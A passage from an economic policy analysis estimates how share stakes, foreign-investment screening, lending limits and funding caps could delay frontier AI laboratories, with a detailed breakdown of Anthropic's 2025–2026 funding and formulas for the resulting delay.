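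The conflict would be sharper at OpenAI, because the government also influences when its models are released. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion. The government could easily absorb that loss, but OpenAI could cite it whenever officials considered a delay. Export policy already creates a similar conflict. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences, so each licence it refuses would cost the Treasury money.

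Sanders's fund would give the whole public an interest in fast growth. His office estimates that it would hold $7 trillion of stock and could initially pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If a slowdown cut the fund's value by 10%, each payment would fall by about $100 at the same payout rate. A politician who wanted to restrain AI would then have to defend smaller cheques as well as face the companies' objections.

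Supporters reply that owners can learn things and block decisions that outsiders cannot. A director could ask about the next training run, which securities law does not require the company to disclose. Senator Bernie Sanders argues in his office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that voting shares and equal representation on each board would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens. Half the votes would probably be enough to do this.

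Small stakes give a government much less influence. The government's shares in Intel came with no board seat or special information rights, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At Anthropic, where the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a 5% shareholder could not stop a training run even if every other outside investor agreed. A government that wants to see a laboratory's training plans would do better to negotiate that right in a contract than to rely on owning shares.

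The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, objects that federal representatives on every AI company's board would share an agenda and could lead rivals to coordinate. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competition, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce that ban. A common owner would still appeal to someone who wants to slow AI development. Anthropic has indicated that it would limit the pace of progress only if its competitors did too, and a commission with half the votes in every laboratory could slow them all at once. Congress would have to specify that a joint safety pause is not illegal coordination.

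A loan creates a smaller conflict of interest for the government than shares do. A lender receives only the agreed payments however valuable the developer becomes, so it has less reason to favour risky growth, although it still wants the developer to survive and repay. The government could reduce the conflict further by having the safety tests judged by an agency that does not manage the investment. Under the CHIPS rules, the commerce secretary awards the money, decides whether a recipient has broken the terms and may waive repayment. The secretary must consult defence and intelligence officials but does not need their consent.

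## How much of one laboratory's funding the levers could reach

Inbound screening, lending limits and conditions on public money each act on a different kind of funding, so each one's effect depends on how much a developer relies on that kind. Anthropic is the best test case because it has published more than its rivals, but it rarely states how much each investor paid, and several of the figures below are rough estimates.

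### Anthropic's funding since 2025

Anthropic's three largest private funding rounds from 2025 to May 2026 raised $108 billion. The first raised $13 billion in 2025, including an investment that GIC (2026), which invests Singapore's foreign reserves, calls significant. GIC and the American fund Coatue led the second, a $30 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced the third, a $65 billion round, and named more than 30 investors in it.

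Anthropic published a breakdown of only part of this money. The May round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier. Amazon supplied $5 billion, and the other $10 billion matches the value of the non-voting shares Google bought. Microsoft and Nvidia put undisclosed sums into the February round, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix put undisclosed sums into the May round. If those five companies paid another $10 billion in total, financial investors would have supplied the remaining $83 billion.

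Foreign states own or back four of the financial investors: GIC and Temasek from Singapore, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and MGX from Abu Dhabi. QIA was Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer until MGX joined in February, according to EnterpriseAM. GIC and MGX held three of the 17 lead and co-lead places in the two 2026 rounds, or 18%. That share of the $83 billion is about $15 billion of state money. The estimate is crude because co-leads may invest very different amounts, and it doesn't count Temasek and QIA, which invested without leading. Private foreign investors, such as Baillie Gifford from Scotland and Brookfield from Canada, might have supplied another $8 billion.

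Anthropic's part of the November IPO came to $79.4 billion before fees, based on the final share count in Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). Seven technology companies bought these shares, which are non-voting (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, 2026). Nvidia agreed to take about $10 billion of the shares.

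The nationality of the IPO's buyers is harder to establish. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individuals (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Some of the demand came from abroad, including a rush of small investors in Singapore (Lim, 2026, *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*). GIC, one of the largest shareholders, plans to stay invested (CNA, 2026, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*). A reasonable guess is that state funds bought 10% of the new shares and other foreign investors another 10%, or about $8 billion each.

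Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic in all, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If that includes its $5 billion from May, at most $13 billion came in other ways, probably mostly through convertible notes, and some of it came before 2025. Cape Fear Advisors value the shares Amazon can claim through its notes at $152.8 billion, but Anthropic received no extra cash as those shares rose in value.

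Anthropic has $6.2 billion of its own debt, and other companies have arranged to borrow up to $49.7 billion for chips and data centres that it will use. Broadcom has also offered to accept $42 billion of notes instead of rent, but this credit counts as funding only as Anthropic uses it. Customers paid Anthropic $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue for all of 2025 was probably about $5 billion, judging by third-quarter revenue of $1.4 billion.

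| Source | Amount | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state funds | $23 billion | 7% | Estimate |
| Other foreign investors | $16 billion | 5% | Estimate |
| American funds and individuals | $123 billion | 38% | Remainder of the share sales |
| Strategic investors | $51 billion | 16% | $41 billion published, $10 billion estimated |
| Amazon's convertible notes | $13 billion | 4% | Upper estimate |
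| Anthropic's own debt | $6 billion | 2% | Published |
| Loans to owners of its chips and data centres | $50 billion | 16% | Published, partly as a maximum |
| Customer revenue | $38 billion | 12% | $33 billion published, $5 billion estimated |
| Total | $320 billion | 100% | |

The total for the years before the IPO is plausible. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then. The three private rounds and Amazon's notes account for $121 billion, which leaves $20 billion for smaller rounds and older investments. The table will become less reliable as Anthropic uses customer revenue to pay the rent that repays the loans, because the same dollars will appear in two rows.

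### From blocked money to lost time

A lever's reach, the share of funding it removes after replacement, is a sum over the sources it affects:

reach = Σ share of funding × fraction the lever can legally stop × (1 − fraction replaced)

Suppose state funds supply 10% of a laboratory's money, a government blocks all of that 10%, and other investors replace 80% of what was blocked. The remaining 20% is not replaced, so the reach is 10% × 100% × 20%, or 2% of the laboratory's funding.

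A growing laboratory would make up such a loss after some time. If its spending multiplies by g each year, a laboratory that has lost a share R of its funding reaches its original spending level after d years, where (1 − R) × g^d = 1. Solving for d gives:

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − R)) ÷ ln(g)

If a laboratory's spending doubles every year, a 2% cut delays it by about 11 days, a 10% cut by about eight weeks and a 50% cut by a year. Anthropic's spending on computing has recently grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate each delay would be half as long.

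### How easily other investors could step in

The replaced fraction matters more than any other number in the formula, and the only direct evidence about it for Anthropic comes from the IPO. A week before trading began, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). If foreigners had placed a fifth of those orders and a new law had cancelled that fifth, the remaining orders would still have covered the shares about 4.8 times.

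Such figures exaggerate real demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more than they want. But even if only a quarter of the remaining orders were serious, Anthropic could still have sold every share. It later increased the number of shares by 19%. So other investors would probably have replaced nearly all of a modest loss of funding in late 2026. This evidence covers only one popular company during a few good weeks.

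### Low and high cases

The cases below assume that spending doubles every year. The low cases assume existing powers or a mild new law, and the high cases assume a much stricter law and fewer replacements.

| Lever | Share of funding affected | Blocked | Replaced | Reach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound screening, low | 7% | 10% | 90% | 0.07% | 9 hours |
| Inbound screening, high | 12% | 100% | 50% | 6% | 33 days |
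| Lending limits, low | 18% | 20% | 80% | 0.7% | 4 days |
| Lending limits, high | 18% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 7 weeks |
| Domestic funding cap, low | 88% | 25% | 50% | 11% | 2 months |
| Domestic funding cap, high | 88% | 75% | 10% | 59% | 16 months |

The low case for inbound screening is tiny because CFIUS cannot review passive stakes. It assumes that a tenth of the state money comes with a board seat or access to technical information, and that CFIUS blocks that tenth. EnterpriseAM wrote in February that it was unclear whether MGX would gain a board seat, so the true fraction could be zero.

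The high case would require Congress to ban all foreign financial investment in frontier laboratories, whether from private or state-owned investors. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a listed company because brokers would have to check the nationality of millions of small buyers. The Straits Times reports that some early shareholders have also been offering their Anthropic stakes to others through special-purpose companies. This arrangement hides the final owner.

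For lending, the low case assumes that banks supply a fifth of the loans and that funds replace most of the loans supervisors stop, much as they took over some leveraged lending after 2014. The high case extends the limit to insurers, bond buyers and private credit. Anthropic could then sell more shares or ask its suppliers for more time to pay. Drawing all $42 billion of Broadcom's credit would replace most of the $56 billion of loans in the table, although Anthropic can use that credit only to pay rent it owes to Broadcom.

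No country has a law like the domestic funding cap in the last two rows. The cap would limit all the outside money an American laboratory could raise, whatever its form or country of origin, exempting only customer revenue. In the low case, the cap blocks a quarter of the money, and the laboratory replaces half of that, for example by asking large customers to pay in advance. In the high case, it blocks three quarters, and the laboratory replaces little of it. The high case is the only row with a delay of more than a year. The laboratories and their investors would fight this proposal harder than any of the others.

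However, Anthropic is becoming less dependent on investors. Its annual revenue run rate rose from $14 billion in February to $81 billion at the end of October. If customers supplied half of its funding instead of 12%, every other share in the table would shrink by 43%. The high case for inbound screening would then fall from 6% to 3.4%, which corresponds to a delay of about 18 days. But EconoTimes reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, so in a dispute with a strategic investor such as Amazon or Google, Anthropic could lose customers as well as capital.

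### Companies that pay from their own profits

Google trains its Gemini models with money from its advertising and cloud businesses. It does not need to sell new shares to pay for them, so inbound screening has almost nothing to block. A cap on outside fundraising would not affect Google's own income either.

Lending limits are a partial exception. The Bank of England's bond forecast suggests that the largest technology firms borrow about 40% of what they invest. If a company borrowed 40% of its budget, a government blocked all of that borrowing and the company replaced 90% of it, the company would lose 4% of its budget and be delayed by about three weeks. Rich companies can replace borrowed money by buying back fewer shares or cutting other projects. A company that could replace only half would lose 20% of its budget and be delayed by about four months. That is more than the high case for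 Anthropic, and it has become more realistic since Google's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter.

A funding cap could therefore delay Anthropic by more than a year without slowing Google at all. It could even help Google. In May, Anthropic listed five gigawatts of Google TPU capacity among its recent deals, and if Anthropic could not pay for it, Google could use some of those chips to train its own models. A government that wanted to slow both companies would have to limit how much they spend on training rather than how much they raise.

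### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats each lost dollar as an equal loss of computing, but Anthropic has far more money than it can spend at once. The IPO and the private sale raised its cash and short-term investments from $131.9 billion to about $237 billion, before fees and the autumn's spending. That is more than three times the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, so a 6% loss of funding would probably cause no delay in the near term. Before trading began, Ortutay warned that the company would run through its cash quickly unless it raised more soon. That warning now looks too pessimistic for 2027, but not for later years, because the commitments total about $895 billion.

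Once a laboratory has used up its spare cash, a funding shortage could suddenly become severe. Suppose a laboratory expects $100 billion in a year and owes $85 billion of it under contracts it cannot cancel. Losing 10% of its income would cut the money left for everything else from $15 billion to $5 billion, and losing 16% would leave it unable to pay its suppliers in full. The formula gives a delay of eight weeks for the first cut and three months for the second, but the second could end in bankruptcy. One investor described Anthropic's spending to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bust.

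Losing one investor may also drive others away. GIC led the February round with Coatue, and smaller investors may have relied on its judgment. If a government had blocked GIC and this had scared them off, the replaced fraction would have been negative. For example, if a ban removed the 7% that comes from state funds and led other investors to withdraw another 3.5%, the reach would be 10.5% and the delay about two months. The opposite could also happen if American investors welcomed the chance to buy a larger stake.

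Falling training costs shorten the delay, because a laboratory with less money can reach the same capability by waiting for cheaper methods. If the cost of training a model of a given capability falls by a factor of c each year, the delay becomes ln(1 ÷ (1 − R)) ÷ ln(g × c). With spending doubling and costs falling to a third each year, a 10% cut delays the laboratory by three weeks instead of eight, and a 50% cut by less than five months instead of a year. This formula may understate the delay, since a laboratory that lost half its research budget would probably discover fewer of the cheaper methods.

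### In a market downturn

A fall in AI share prices would make most of these levers stronger. Credit and listing markets showed signs of strain even in the month of the IPO. Ortutay reported that borrowing had become more expensive, that lenders feared AI companies had taken on too much debt, and that several technology companies had recently abandoned plans to list. Ortutay also quoted Rich Lesser of Boston Consulting Group, who expects AI valuations to go up and down for many years, but more up than down.

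In the current boom, a ban on state funds might affect 7% of Anthropic's funding, and other investors might replace 80% of that. The ban would then reach 1.4% of the funding and cause a delay of about a week. In a slump, patient state funds might supply 20% of new money because other investors had left, and the remaining investors might replace only a fifth of what the ban removed. The ban would then reach 16% of the funding, and the delay would be about eight months if spending were growing by 30% a year instead of doubling.

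Suppliers would be less able to fill the funding gap in a slump. Google's and Amazon's later payments to Anthropic depend on the company meeting targets for revenue and computing capacity, which it might miss. Anthropic would pay 9% annual interest on Broadcom's notes, or 13% if it issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, according to Rijo. At the higher rate, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.5 billion over three years instead of $1.3 billion.

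The eight months would add to a slowdown the market had already caused, so a government might see less reason to act. It would also face pressure to allow foreign investment, because a laboratory that ran out of cash could default on leases whose payments are used to repay loans from insurers and other investors.
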